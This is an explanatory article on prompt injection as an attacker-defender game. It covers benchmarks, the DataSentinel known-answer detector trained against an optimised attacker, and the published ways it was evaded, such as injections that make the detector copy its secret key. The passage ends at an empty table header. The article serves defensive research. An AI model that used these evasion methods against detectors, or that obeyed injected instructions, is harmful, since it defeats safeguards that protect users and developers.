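# Prompt injection as a game between attacker and defender: minimax detection and adversarial disturbance models

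## Prompt injection, detectors and minimax games

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places instructions in material that the model reads as data, and the model then performs the attacker's task instead of the user's. The name dates from 2022. An injection is indirect when the material arrives through a web page, a document or the output of a tool, so that the attacker never touches the system directly. Indirect injections already appear on the open web. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied their prevalence and objectives in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes how Google searched a repository of 2–3 billion crawled pages per month.

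An attacker can study a defence and rewrite the injected text to get past it, so some researchers model prompt injection as a game in which the attacker chooses the text to use against a detector or an agent. Others treat injected text as a worst-case disturbance to a feedback loop, much as a control engineer treats wind on an aircraft flown by autopilot.

### Target task and injected task

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) also uses this example. Summarising the page is the target task, which consists of an instruction, usually from the application's developer, and the target data, here the text of the page. The model that writes the summary is the backend model. Now suppose the page's owner adds a passage, aimed at the model and not at human readers, to make the summary recommend a site the owner controls. Producing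 that recommendation is the injected task, and the page with the added passage is contaminated data.

Until 2023 the literature consisted mostly of case studies. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the first general definition. Write $s^t$ and $x^t$ for the instruction and data of the target task, and $s^e$ and $x^e$ for those of the injected task. An attack is then a function $\mathcal{A}$ that builds contaminated data out of the other pieces:

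$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

Without an attack, the backend model receives $s^t$ followed by $x^t$. The attacker can replace $x^t$ with $\tilde{x}$ but cannot alter $s^t$. Attacks differ only in how $\mathcal{A}$ joins the pieces, and the injected task can be anything.

The definition made it possible to measure an attack's success. The 2023 study tested five attacks and ten defences on seven language tasks. Each task served as both target and injected task, giving 49 pairings. Across ten models, the strongest attack reached an average score of 0.62 on the injected tasks, where 1 is perfect performance, and none of the defences sufficed. Those models are long out of date, but later papers still use the study's vocabulary.

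Prompt injection resembles an older attack, the adversarial example, in which a slight change to an input makes a model give a wrong answer. In the standard illustration, an image classifier labels a retouched picture of a panda as a monkey. The classifier is still doing its task but gets the answer wrong, as does a spam filter that passes a doctored spam message. A prompt injection can change the task itself by adding an instruction, so that the filter writes a summary or prints a link. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, as the OECD describes it, also separates the two, listing evasion among attacks on predictive AI and direct and indirect prompt injection among attacks on generative AI.

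A prompt injection contains a foreign instruction that a detector can look for, whereas researchers have long struggled to detect adversarial examples that adapt to the detector. Liu and colleagues concede that when the injected task is the same as the target task, the attacker can use adversarial examples instead, and their detector does worse.

The border between prompt injection and adversarial examples is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested injections that ask for something close to the legitimate answer, such as a workshop announcement that is correct except for the starting time. Like other injections, these contain an instruction, but like adversarial examples, they produce a wrong answer to the right task. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, a baseline with fixed attack targets succeeded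 within three attempts in 3.2% of cases. When the target was a plausible but incorrect answer, the rate was 36.7%. In other attacks, the model could complete the user's task properly and add something harmful. The 2023 definition, under which the injected task replaces the target task, fits these cases poorly. It is safer to count an attack as successful whenever the model carries out the injected task, whatever else it does.

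### Why the backend model cannot be relied on

Parameterised queries fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending the command and the user's input to the database engine separately, so that the engine never executes the input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why this fix does not work for language models. A model receives the developer's request and a web page as one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all of it, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers mark where each part begins and ends with delimiters and role tags, which label a passage as coming from, say, the user or a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that these marks do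 not create a hard security boundary, because a model has only a trained tendency to respect them.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure that tendency. Take a task instruction $s$, data $d$ and a short extra request $x$, the probe. Run the model $g$ once with the probe in the data and once with the probe in the instruction, and measure the distance $\mathcal{D}$ between the two distributions of outputs, averaged over many cases:

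$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\, x+d),\; g(s+x,\, d)\big)$$

A model that simply joins its two inputs behaves identically in both runs and scores zero. Nobody can compute the exact distance for a real model, so the study used 9,160 cases in which the probe has an answer that is easy to recognize in the output. In one case, the task is to judge the sentiment of a business text and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows, so the word "murder" in the output shows that the model answered the probe. The practical score is the share of probes that the model ignored when they were in the data, out of those it answered when they were in the instruction. No tested model scored high. Prompt engineering and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful.

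Part of the cause is the first step of processing, where the model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. An ordinary model gives a word the same embedding wherever it appears, and later layers have to work out its role from context. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotated the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees, then trained models on ordinary instruction-following without any examples of attacks. Compared with the same models without the rotation, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. This small change helped, but more than a quarter of the attacks in the second benchmark still worked, even though every token was clearly marked as instruction or data.

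Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation for why labels are weak in ordinary models. They trained simple classifiers to recognise role tags from a model's internal activations, using identical text under different tags so that only the tag varied. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation and found that style outweighed the tags. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as 85% "reasoning" under the correct tag, 83% with no tags, and 85% under a tag marking everything as the user's words. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

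*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims an impossibility theorem, which states that when instructions and data share one set of embeddings, training can improve average behaviour but cannot guarantee robustness in the worst case. Even if the theorem holds, it does not establish how often an attacker reaches the worst case or what resources that requires.

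### Detectors and error rates

Many systems therefore use a second model, called a detection model, to label the page clean or contaminated before it reaches the backend model. The detector's false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it labels contaminated, and its false negative rate is the share of contaminated inputs it labels clean. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags every page has a false negative rate of zero but is useless. Liu and colleagues expect developers to abandon a detector that raises many false alarms.

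The attack success rate is the share of attacked episodes in which the system carries out the injected task. If the system has a detector, an injection has to get past it and then work on the backend model. If the detector misses 20% of contaminated pages and the backend model follows half of the injections on those pages, the attack success rate is 10%. Papers count successes differently. Gong and colleagues count a case as a success if any of three attempts works, which produces higher rates than counting a single attempt.

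Some injections give a detector little evidence. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) used pairs of professional emails that differ in a single clause, where only the context makes one of them an injection. The injection classifier Prompt Guard 2, given only the email, scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

### A game with two detectors

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a fixed strategy of the opponent. A pure strategy is a single choice, and a mixed strategy is a set of probabilities with which a player picks among pure strategies.

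Suppose a defender has two detectors but can run only one on each page, and an attacker can write injections in two styles. The table gives invented probabilities that an injection gets through.

| | Injection style 1 | Injection style 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Detector B | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the backend model obeys every injection that reaches it and we ignore false alarms, the game is zero-sum, because the attacker wants to raise the share of injections that succeed and the defender wants to lower it.

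If the defender visibly installs detector A, the attacker's best response is style 2, which gets through with probability 0.8. Against detector B, the best response is style 1, which gets through with probability 0.6. A defender whose choice is visible therefore does best with B, which limits the attacker's probability of success to 0.6. If the attacker had to reveal the style first, the defender would use detector A against style 1 and detector B against style 2, and with the same detectors and texts the attacker would succeed with probability at most 0.2. Testing with a static attack, one fixed without regard to the defence, can be badly misleading here. If the test set contains only style 1, detector A looks excellent because attacks get through with probability only 0.1, but an attacker who adapts to it succeeds with probability 0.8.

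The defender can improve on 0.6 by choosing between the detectors at random. Suppose the defender uses A with probability $p$, making a new choice for each page that the attacker can't see. Style 1 gets through with probability $0.1p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.5p$, and style 2 with probability $0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$. Raising $p$ lowers the first probability and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $p = 4/11$. Both styles then succeed with probability 23/55, or about 0.42. The attacker can secure the same success rate against either detector by using style 1 with probability 6/11 and style 2 otherwise.

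That number is the minimax value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has one. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that the lowest loss one side can guarantee by randomizing over its strategies equals the highest gain the other side can guarantee.

The defender can publish the figure 4/11 without helping the attacker, who still gets 0.42 from either style, but the result of the draw must stay secret. An attacker who learns which detector is running before writing the page gets 0.8 against A and 0.6 against B, or about 0.67 on average, so the defender would have done better to run B every time. Conitzer shows more generally that if the opponent sees the result of the draw before acting, randomising gains nothing over the best pure choice.

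Even a secret draw protects less well against repeated attacks. If the defender draws a detector once and keeps it for a year, the attacker has time to find out which one it is. Drawing again for each attempt prevents that, but if each attempt succeeds with probability 0.42, the probability of at least one success in three independent attempts is still 0.80.

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, responds after seeing it. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, describe one at Los Angeles airport, where police used software to randomise checkpoints and dog patrols on the assumption that an attacker would watch the pattern before choosing a target. They note that in finite zero-sum games, the defender's best mixed strategy is the same whether or not the attacker can observe the probabilities.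 In other games, committing first can raise a player's payoff. Conitzer gives an example in which a player gets a payoff of 1 when both sides move at once, 2 by committing openly to a pure strategy, and up to 2.5 by committing to a mixed one.

### What a game model has to specify

In prompt injection, the defender normally moves first. Its strategy is the rule that determines the detector's verdict, and it normally fixes that rule before the attacker writes anything, even though the detector gives its verdict after reading the text. *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses this order. A controller commits to a policy for trusting and repairing the model's context, and the attacker responds over many turns. *MAGIC* (2026), which deals with the search for prompts that make a model behave unsafely and not with injection, has the attacker move first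 and requires the defender to give a best response to every prompt. A defence that met that standard would be very strong, but correspondingly hard to achieve.

Models also differ in how much the attacker knows. The 2023 benchmark assumed an attacker ignorant of the application's internals. *DataSentinel* assumes one who knows the backend model, the detection model and the template of the detector's instruction, and lacks only a randomly drawn secret key. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) assumes an attacker between these two, who knows neither the detector nor its threshold but can query the defended agent and adjust the text accordingly. A guarantee against a well-informed attacker also holds against ignorant ones if they face the same defence and have the same powers to write, but a guarantee against an ignorant attacker does not necessarily hold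 against a well-informed one.

What the attacker can write is a separate assumption. Liu and colleagues let the attacker rewrite the target data freely. Gong and colleagues allow only additions at designated places and keep the original text intact, which fits an attacker who comments under an article better than one who owns the page. Disturbance models instead define the attacker's limits by the size of the disturbance that injected text causes in a system's state.

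The two sides' payoffs also need not be opposite. *CoER* (2026) models a tool-using agent under attack as a Markov game, which has many steps and in which both sides' actions determine what happens next. The attacker wants to compromise the agent, while the defender wants the user's task finished and the agent uncompromised. If the agent refuses to open any document, both sides lose, so the game is not zero-sum and the minimax theorem does not apply.

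Even a zero-sum game is hard to solve when it is very large. Conitzer notes that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves finite zero-sum games in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. The table for the two detectors has four entries, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ passages of just twenty tokens, so a table with a column for each possible injection is too large to write out. *DataSentinel* instead uses optimisation to search for strong injections and trains the detection model against the ones it finds. A single trained detector with fixed weights is a pure strategy, so it is in the same position as the defender who concedes 0.6, except for any part of the defence, such as the secret key, that the defender draws afresh and keeps hidden.

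## Training a detector against an optimised attacker

*DataSentinel*, which Liu and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025, treats detector training as a minimax problem in which an optimiser takes the attacker's place. The detector identifies injected prompts using an older rule called known-answer detection.

### Known-answer detection

The defender draws a random string, the secret key, and instructs the detection model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows. The page under inspection comes next in the prompt. On a page without instructions, the model has only one thing to do and repeats the key. On a page with an injected instruction, it may follow that instruction instead, and then the key is missing from the output. Write $g$ for the detection model, $s^d$ for the detection instruction, $k$ for the key inside it and $\oplus$ for joining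 two texts. The detector flags data $x$ as contaminated if

$$k \notin g(s^d \oplus x)$$

The key has to stay secret because an attacker who knew it could try to make it appear in the output anyway. The 2023 benchmark used seven random characters, which allows about eight billion keys even if every character is a capital letter. The detection model can carry out the injected task without doing harm, since the defender only searches its output for the key.

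In that benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared the rule with four other detectors. Perplexity detection flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and a windowed version does this for each stretch of the text. Naive detection prompts a model to classify the text as safe or unsafe to pass on. Response-based detection checks whether the backend model's output is a valid answer to the target task. The table gives the range of error rates over seven target tasks against the Combined Attack, which joins several handcrafted techniques and was the strongest attack in the study.

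| Detector | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.77–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.40–0.99 | 0.00–0.04 |
| Naive question to a model | 0.00 | 0.15–0.93 |
| Response-based | 0.15–1.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Known-answer | 0.00–0.12 | 0.00–0.07 |

Perplexity detection fails because contaminated text still reads well. Response-based detection misses every injection when the target task is grammar correction or summarisation, because almost any text could pass as an answer to those tasks. Known-answer detection has the best combination of false positive and false negative rates. However, each false positive rate comes from only 100 clean samples, so the true rate could be as high as about 3% even when the measured rate is zero.

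The Combined Attack also makes known-answer detection look more effective than it is. When the injected task was sentiment analysis and the target task was grammar correction, known-answer detection missed 53% of injections that were simply appended to the clean text, and 76% and 86% of two other handcrafted kinds. The missed injections were effective, with average scores of 0.75 to 0.92 on the injected task. A forceful injection is detected because it overrides the detection instruction as well as the target instruction, but a milder one can leave the detection instruction in effect and still make the backend model perform the injected task.

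### Making the detection model more susceptible

The dangerous injections are therefore those that the backend model follows and the detection model ignores. The benchmark used GPT-4 for both, so the difference must have come from the prompts. An instruction to repeat a key and ignore everything else is probably harder to override than an instruction to correct someone's grammar. The rule is reliable only if the detection model follows every injection that the backend model would follow, so a model trained to resist injections is a poor choice for detection.

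In 2023, Liu and colleagues left open whether a different detection instruction would be easier to override and how well known-answer detection would work against attacks adapted to it. *DataSentinel* addresses both questions by fine-tuning the detection model to be more susceptible to injection, rather than changing the instruction. After training, even a mild injected instruction should make the model fail to repeat the key, but it should still repeat the key on a clean page.

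More capable models seem to be more susceptible to prompt injection. Across the ten models in the 2023 benchmark, the average score on injected tasks rose with model size (correlation 0.63). Liu and colleagues suspected that larger models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. A developer who uses separate models for the backend and for detection can train the backend model to resist injections and the detection model to follow them.

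### The attacker's and the defender's objectives

Both objectives use the cross-entropy loss. If a model produces the desired output with probability $P$, the loss is $-\ln P$, which is zero when the output is certain and grows as it becomes less likely. The notation $\ell(g(s^d \oplus x), k)$ denotes the loss of the detection model $g$ on the key $k$ when the model reads the data $x$.

The attacker wants the contaminated data $\tilde{x}$ to do two things. The backend model $f$, given the target instruction $s^t$ followed by $\tilde{x}$, should produce $y^e$, the response that carries out the injected task. The detection model, given $\tilde{x}$, should still return the key. For a single page, and with equal weight on the two goals, the attacker's problem is

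$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; \Big[-\ell\big(f(s^t \oplus \tilde{x}),\, y^e\big) \;-\; \ell\big(g(s^d \oplus \tilde{x}),\, k\big)\Big]$$

If we treat the two outcomes as independent, this objective is the logarithm of the attack success rate, because the sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of a product.

The defender chooses the weights of $g$. On the clean target data $x^t$ the key should appear, so the defender wants a low loss there. On the contaminated data the key should be missing, so the defender wants a high loss and subtracts it:

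$$\min_{g}\; \Big[\ell\big(g(s^d \oplus x^t),\, k\big) \;-\; \ell\big(g(s^d \oplus \tilde{x}),\, k\big)\Big]$$

Putting the two together gives the minimax problem:

$$\min_{g}\,\max_{\tilde{x}}\; \Big[\ell\big(g(s^d \oplus x^t),\, k\big) - \ell\big(g(s^d \oplus \tilde{x}),\, k\big) - \ell\big(f(s^t \oplus \tilde{x}),\, y^e\big)\Big]$$

The attacker cannot change the first term, which depends only on clean data, and the defender cannot change the third, which depends only on the backend model. They compete over the middle term, the probability of the key on contaminated data, which the attacker wants to raise and the defender wants to lower, so the game is zero-sum. The third term stops the simulated attacker from "evading" the detector with harmless text that the backend model would also ignore.

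The key $k$ appears in the attacker's objective, so the attacker simulated in training knows the key and can aim at one particular output. *DataSentinel* assumes that a real attacker does not know the key, and so has to write text that works for keys it has never seen. In this respect, the detector trains against a better-informed attacker than the one it is expected to face.

### The loss in numbers

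Suppose that the detection model returns the key with probability 0.9 on a clean page and 0.2 on a contaminated one. The loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ on the clean page and $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ on the contaminated page. The defender minimises the clean-page loss minus the contaminated-page loss, which is about $-1.50$. Now the attacker rewrites the injection so that the key comes back with probability 0.7 instead of 0.2. If the injection's effect on the backend model stays the same, only the contaminated-page loss changes. It falls to $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$, which raises the defender's objective to about $-0.25$.

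The rewriting also ensures that the detector passes the page, at least if the model always picks the most likely next token. The probability of the whole key is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if the product is above 0.5, every token's probability is above 0.5 too, and the model is certain to output the key. The next update of the detection model is therefore meant to lower the key's probability from 0.7. If that probability dropped to 0.1 without any change on clean pages, the loss would fall to about $-2.20$.

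The loss does not track the two error rates perfectly. A second detection model that returns the key with probability 0.5 on clean pages and 0.1 on contaminated ones has a loss of about $-1.61$. This is better than the first model's $-1.50$, even though the second model fails to return the key on half of clean pages. Because the loss is logarithmic, halving the probability on contaminated pages always lowers it by about 0.69, whether the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.002 to 0.001. The drop from 0.002 to 0.001 makes almost no difference to security. A low training loss therefore does not prove a low false positive rate, which has to be measured separately on clean data.

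### The training procedure

*DataSentinel* narrows the attacker's search by giving all contaminated data one form:

$$\tilde{x} = x^t \oplus z \oplus s^e \oplus x^e$$

Here $s^e$ and $x^e$ are again the instruction and data of the injected task, and $z$ is a separator, a string of tokens between the clean text and the injected task. The simulated attacker can change only $z$, and it has to use the same $z$ for many samples at once. Training then goes as follows:

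1. Sample an injected task and join it to clean target data with the separator in between.
2. Keep the detection model fixed and search for a separator that raises the attacker's objective, averaged over the samples.
3. Keep the separator fixed and update the detection model so that it returns the key on the clean data and loses it on the contaminated data.
4. Start again with the updated detection model, for three rounds in all.

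The search in the second step uses greedy coordinate gradient, a method for optimising text. Ordinary gradient descent changes numbers by small amounts, which is impossible with tokens because they are discrete. Greedy coordinate gradient instead uses the gradient to estimate which token replacements at each position would help, tries some of the promising ones on the model and keeps the best. It needs access to the internals of both models because the attacker's objective contains both $f$ and $g$. A developer who can reach the backend model only through an API would have to use a substitute for it during training.

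Sharing one separator across the training samples greatly reduces computation because each round needs only one search. If the attacker wrote a separate string for each of 1,000 samples, every round would need 1,000 searches, and these would have to start over whenever the detection model changed.

The price is a weaker opponent. Suppose one separator makes the detection model return the key with probability 0.7 on a first page and 0.1 on a second, and another separator does the reverse. An attacker who can choose a separator for each page gets 0.7 on both, and with the clean probability still at 0.9, the defender's loss is $-0.25$ on each. An attacker who has to use the same separator on both pages gets 0.7 on one and 0.1 on the other, for an average loss of about $-1.22$. If $J_i(z)$ stands for the attacker's objective on page $i$, the general statement is

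$$\max_{z}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(z) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{z_i} J_i(z_i)$$

Training uses the left-hand side, while the right-hand side measures what an attacker can achieve by tailoring the separator to each page. Even the right-hand side leaves out a real attacker's ability to reword the injected instruction, move it or rewrite the page around it. Although the simulated attacker knows more than a real one, it can change less of the text, so a detector's success against it does not limit what a real attacker can achieve.

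The procedure differs from the minimax problem in two further ways. First, the search may stop at a separator that is good but not the best, in which case the attacker's score in training is lower than the maximum in the formula. A guarantee would need an upper bound on the score of any attacker. Second, alternating between the two sides may not converge. In the game with detectors A and B, a defender who always switched to the better detector against the latest injection style would alternate between A and B forever. Fine-tuning changes a detector gradually, so what the model learned in the first round may well survive the third, but alternating updates do not guarantee it. *DataSentinel* is best understood as a way of producing difficult training examples, with the minimax problem as the reason for choosing them.

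### Tests on known attacks

Liu and colleagues tested the trained detector on seven target tasks and against nine existing attacks. Their baselines included Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, and known-answer detection without the special training. The paper's text reports false negative rates of up to 0.07, but the highest rate in its appendix tables is 0.02. Either rate is a large improvement on a rule that could miss 86% of one kind of attack in 2023. Neither covers cases where the injected task is the same as the target task.

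The paper also reports good results against attacks adapted to the detector, but that claim has held up less well. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) later evaded known-answer detectors, including this one.

Prompt Guard, one of the baselines, dates from 2024. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors on the ordinary outputs of an agent's tools and found that Prompt Guard's 2025 successor raises far fewer false alarms. A comparison with the 2024 version is therefore no longer enough to decide whether a developer should prefer *DataSentinel* to a conventional classifier.

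In use, the detector requires one extra language model call for each piece of data, and the model has to read all of that data. Its answer for a clean page is short because it contains little more than the key. The developer also has to fine-tune the model, but only once. Liu and colleagues noted in 2023 that a detector does not recover the clean text from a contaminated page, so the application still fails to do the target task. An attacker who only wants to stop a page from being summarised therefore succeeds when the detector flags it.

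### What the game contributes

The improvement over the original rule combines the effects of making the detection model more susceptible and training it against an optimised separator. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues trained a variant without a simulated attacker. For 3,000 iterations, it trained only on the simplest attack from the 2023 benchmark, in which the injected task follows the clean text with no special separator. This variant also learns to omit the key when the input contains an injected instruction. Any advantage the full method has over it therefore comes from the attacker's search, and is most likely to appear on attacks whose separators differ from anything in the variant's training.

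A second comparison tests adversarial training without the key. SSFTD-G, a classifier that went through the same kind of training but labels data directly as clean or contaminated, still had high false positive rates. Training against an optimised attacker is therefore not enough to produce a usable detector, and the known-answer rule also contributes. A likely reason is that an ordinary model can already repeat a key before fine-tuning, so on clean pages the training only has to preserve that ability. A classifier has to learn from examples what clean text looks like, and difficult contaminated examples can push it towards flagging clean text.

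Liu and colleagues' ablations, which vary one setting at a time, raise doubts about the strength of the simulated attacker. By default, the attacker's search runs for ten iterations in each round. In its standard form, greedy coordinate gradient changes one token per iteration, so the default search can change at most ten tokens. Yet the paper describes the results as consistently good above about 100 iterations. The default may still have been enough for the nine attacks in the main tests, since most of them do not require training against the stronger attacker that a longer search would produce. But anyone who wants to use the method against determined attackers has good reason to run a longer search.

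### Tests by other groups

Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) found in *PromptSleuth* that the detector was nearly perfect on its own benchmark but much weaker on a broader one they built, where its false negative rate reached 0.4878 with a false positive rate of only 0.0001. The new benchmark starts from the data used for *DataSentinel* and from AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents with tools. It adds injections that plead with or threaten the model, injections inside structured data formats, and inputs that mix several tasks.

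These error rates fit the way the detector works. In the worst case, the detection model returned the key on almost half of the contaminated inputs, so the fine-tuning had not made it susceptible enough to those kinds of injection. Most of them word or arrange the injected task differently from the training data, and the simulated attacker could not change either feature. Wang and colleagues designed their benchmark alongside a rival detector, so their choice of attacks may favour their own method. Even so, the attacks were fixed and not optimised against *DataSentinel*, and a detector trained for the worst case should do better on them.

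*WAInjectBench* (2025) tested detectors on the kind of text that web agents read. *DataSentinel* was one of the two best individual text detectors, with consistently few false alarms, and the study attributes its detection rates to the game-theoretic training. However, it caught 98% of the injections from one attack and none from several others, so an average over attacks is a poor summary of its performance.

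The training also does not transfer well to the related problem of prompt leaking, where queries try to make an application reveal its hidden system prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested the released detection model on such queries, and it flagged 38.3% of them. According to the study, many of these queries simply ask for information without trying to divert the model to another task. The detector was not trained for this task, so the result does not count against its performance on injections, but developers cannot rely on the detector to protect against leaks.

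### Instructions that belong in the data

All of these tests measure false alarms on data that mostly contains no instructions, but real data often contains them. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker and gets back advice to simplify the long sentences. This advice is an instruction, and the user wants it. The paper argues that existing detectors, including *DataSentinel*, typically treat any instruction in the data as malicious and therefore raise false alarms on inputs like this one. The criticism carries some weight because two of the paper's five authors also worked on *DataSentinel*.

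The detection model takes as input $s^d \oplus x$, the detection instruction and the data, but not the target instruction $s^t$. Its verdict on a page therefore cannot depend on what the user asked for, so the grammar checker's advice gets the same verdict whether the user wanted help with a text or wanted to book a flight. Training for susceptibility may even make this worse, since a model that fails to return the key at the slightest instruction will also fail to return it when the instruction is harmless. The simulated attacker in the minimax problem never provides examples of harmless instructions, because every instruction it inserts belongs to an injected task.

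Jia and colleagues sort inputs into three classes: those with an instruction that conflicts with the intended task, those with an instruction that serves it, and those with no instruction. Their detector uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each other token. It measures how strongly the tokens of a tool's output attend to the user's request, and conflicting instructions attend to it less. A classifier trained on the three classes was better at finding conflicting instructions than one trained only to separate them from everything else. This is probably because helpful and harmful instructions can use very similar words, so a classifier needs separately labelled examples of both to learn the difference.

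### When the target task and the injected task are the same

The detector in *DataSentinel* performed worst when the target task and the injected task were both sentiment analysis, missing 87% of contaminated inputs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to adversarial examples. An attacker who wants a negative film review classified as positive doesn't need to inject a different task, because the model is already judging sentiment. The attacker only needs to change the text until the model misclassifies it.

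Known-answer detection works poorly here because text that only misleads the model about a film does not compete with the instruction to repeat a key. The detection model repeats the key, and the detector passes the review. Making the detection model more susceptible to instructions does not help when the text contains no instruction. Response-based detection had the same weakness in the 2023 benchmark, because "positive" is a valid answer to a question about sentiment and so gives no sign of an attack.

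Such attacks are a realistic form of prompt injection. A job applicant, for instance, wants the screening software to keep working but accept one résumé. *AlignSentinel* compares the data with the target instruction, but this might not catch such attacks either, since a misleading sentence in a film review does not contradict the user's request.

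## Why a minimax-trained detector can still be evaded

An attacker who has studied the detector in *DataSentinel* can also evade it in many cases where the injected task differs from the target task. One reason is that the attacker simulated in training searches only a small part of what a real attacker can write. The other is that the known-answer rule allows an injected instruction to produce the output that marks a page as clean.

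### A restricted attacker gives only a lower bound

Let $J_g(x)$ be the defender's loss when the detector $g$ faces the contaminated text $x$. Write $X$ for all the texts that a real attacker could write, $S$ for the part of $X$ that training searches, and $\hat{x}$ for the text that the search finds. Then

$$J_g(\hat{x}) \;\le\; \max_{x \in S} J_g(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} J_g(x)$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat{x}$ is one of the texts in $S$, and the second because $S$ is part of $X$. The loss reached in training is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which can be much higher. A restricted search can also lead the defender to choose the wrong detector, just as testing only against injection style 1 made detector A look better than B.

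The short search in *DataSentinel* accounts for the first inequality. Each round starts from the previous round's separator, so with default settings the three rounds add up to a search of only thirty steps. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that optimising a 20-token suffix with the same method takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step.

The shared separator accounts for the second inequality, and the choice of injected tasks shrinks $S$ further. The default training set has 500 tasks, all with the same summarisation instruction, and each round samples one of them as the injected task. The simulated attacker therefore uses at most three injected prompts in all of training, and these differ only in the data that follows the instruction.

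Liu and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the attacker may weaken it, but reply that the detector still caught attacks that optimised the entire text. Those attacks also came from a limited search, so their miss rates are lower bounds too. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about image classifiers, where optimising attacks inside the training loop has produced real robustness, but only against the kinds of attack that the optimiser searched.

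### When the injection itself produces the key

A better search would help only if the defender had a good response to the texts it found. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the known-answer rule makes such a response hard to find. They distinguish two ways in which the detection model can return the key while it reads contaminated data:

- With probability $\varepsilon_1$, the model obeys the detection instruction despite the contamination.
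- With probability $\varepsilon_2$, it obeys the injected instruction. The key is then normally missing from the output, but an attacker can write an instruction whose correct output is the key.

Let $I$ be 1 if carrying out the injected instruction produces the key, and 0 if it does not. The false negative rate is then

$$\text{FNR} = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \cdot I$$

Against an ordinary injection, $I$ is 0 and the detector's error rate is $\varepsilon_1$. Against an injection written to make the detection model output the key, $I$ is 1 and the error rate rises to $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. The key is drawn at random so that the attacker can't guess it, but the attacker doesn't need to know it. The key appears in the same prompt as the injected text, so the detection model can copy it.

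Suppose, for illustration, that an untuned model obeys the detection instruction 30% of the time, the injected instruction 60% of the time, and neither 10% of the time. It misses 30% of ordinary injections and 90% of injections written to make it output the key, because it catches the second kind only when it obeys neither instruction. After fine-tuning for susceptibility, the three figures might be 1%, 95% and 4%. The model would then miss only 1% of ordinary injections but 96% of those written to make it output the key.

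Choudhary and colleagues conclude that training that lowers $\varepsilon_1$ tends to raise $\varepsilon_2$, which is a claim about what models learn in practice, not a theorem. The training loss in *DataSentinel* penalises outputting the key on contaminated data but does not reward carrying out the injected task. A model that printed a meaningless word whenever it detected an instruction in the data would do very well on this loss and have both $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ equal to zero.

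The released detector can follow an injected instruction and still return the key from its detection instruction. Choudhary and colleagues gave it 500 detection instructions, each with a different random key, together with an injected instruction that asked for the key and an extra word. The detector returned both in 94.8% of cases. The detection instruction doesn't mention the extra word, so the detector must have been following the injected instruction.

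### The 2025 re-test

For their main attack, Choudhary and colleagues wrote injections by hand that lead the detection model to return the key and the backend model to perform the injected task. They used no optimisation or access to the models' weights, and assumed only that the attacker knows the template of the detection instruction, as *DataSentinel* also assumes. They tested the released detector, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, on 600 contaminated inputs for each of seven injected tasks, and ran the untuned Mistral-7B for comparison. The table gives the error rates in per cent, with false positive rates for clean data from each task and false negative rates for attacks that inject that task.

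| Task | False positives, untuned | False positives, fine-tuned | False negatives, untuned | False negatives, fine-tuned |
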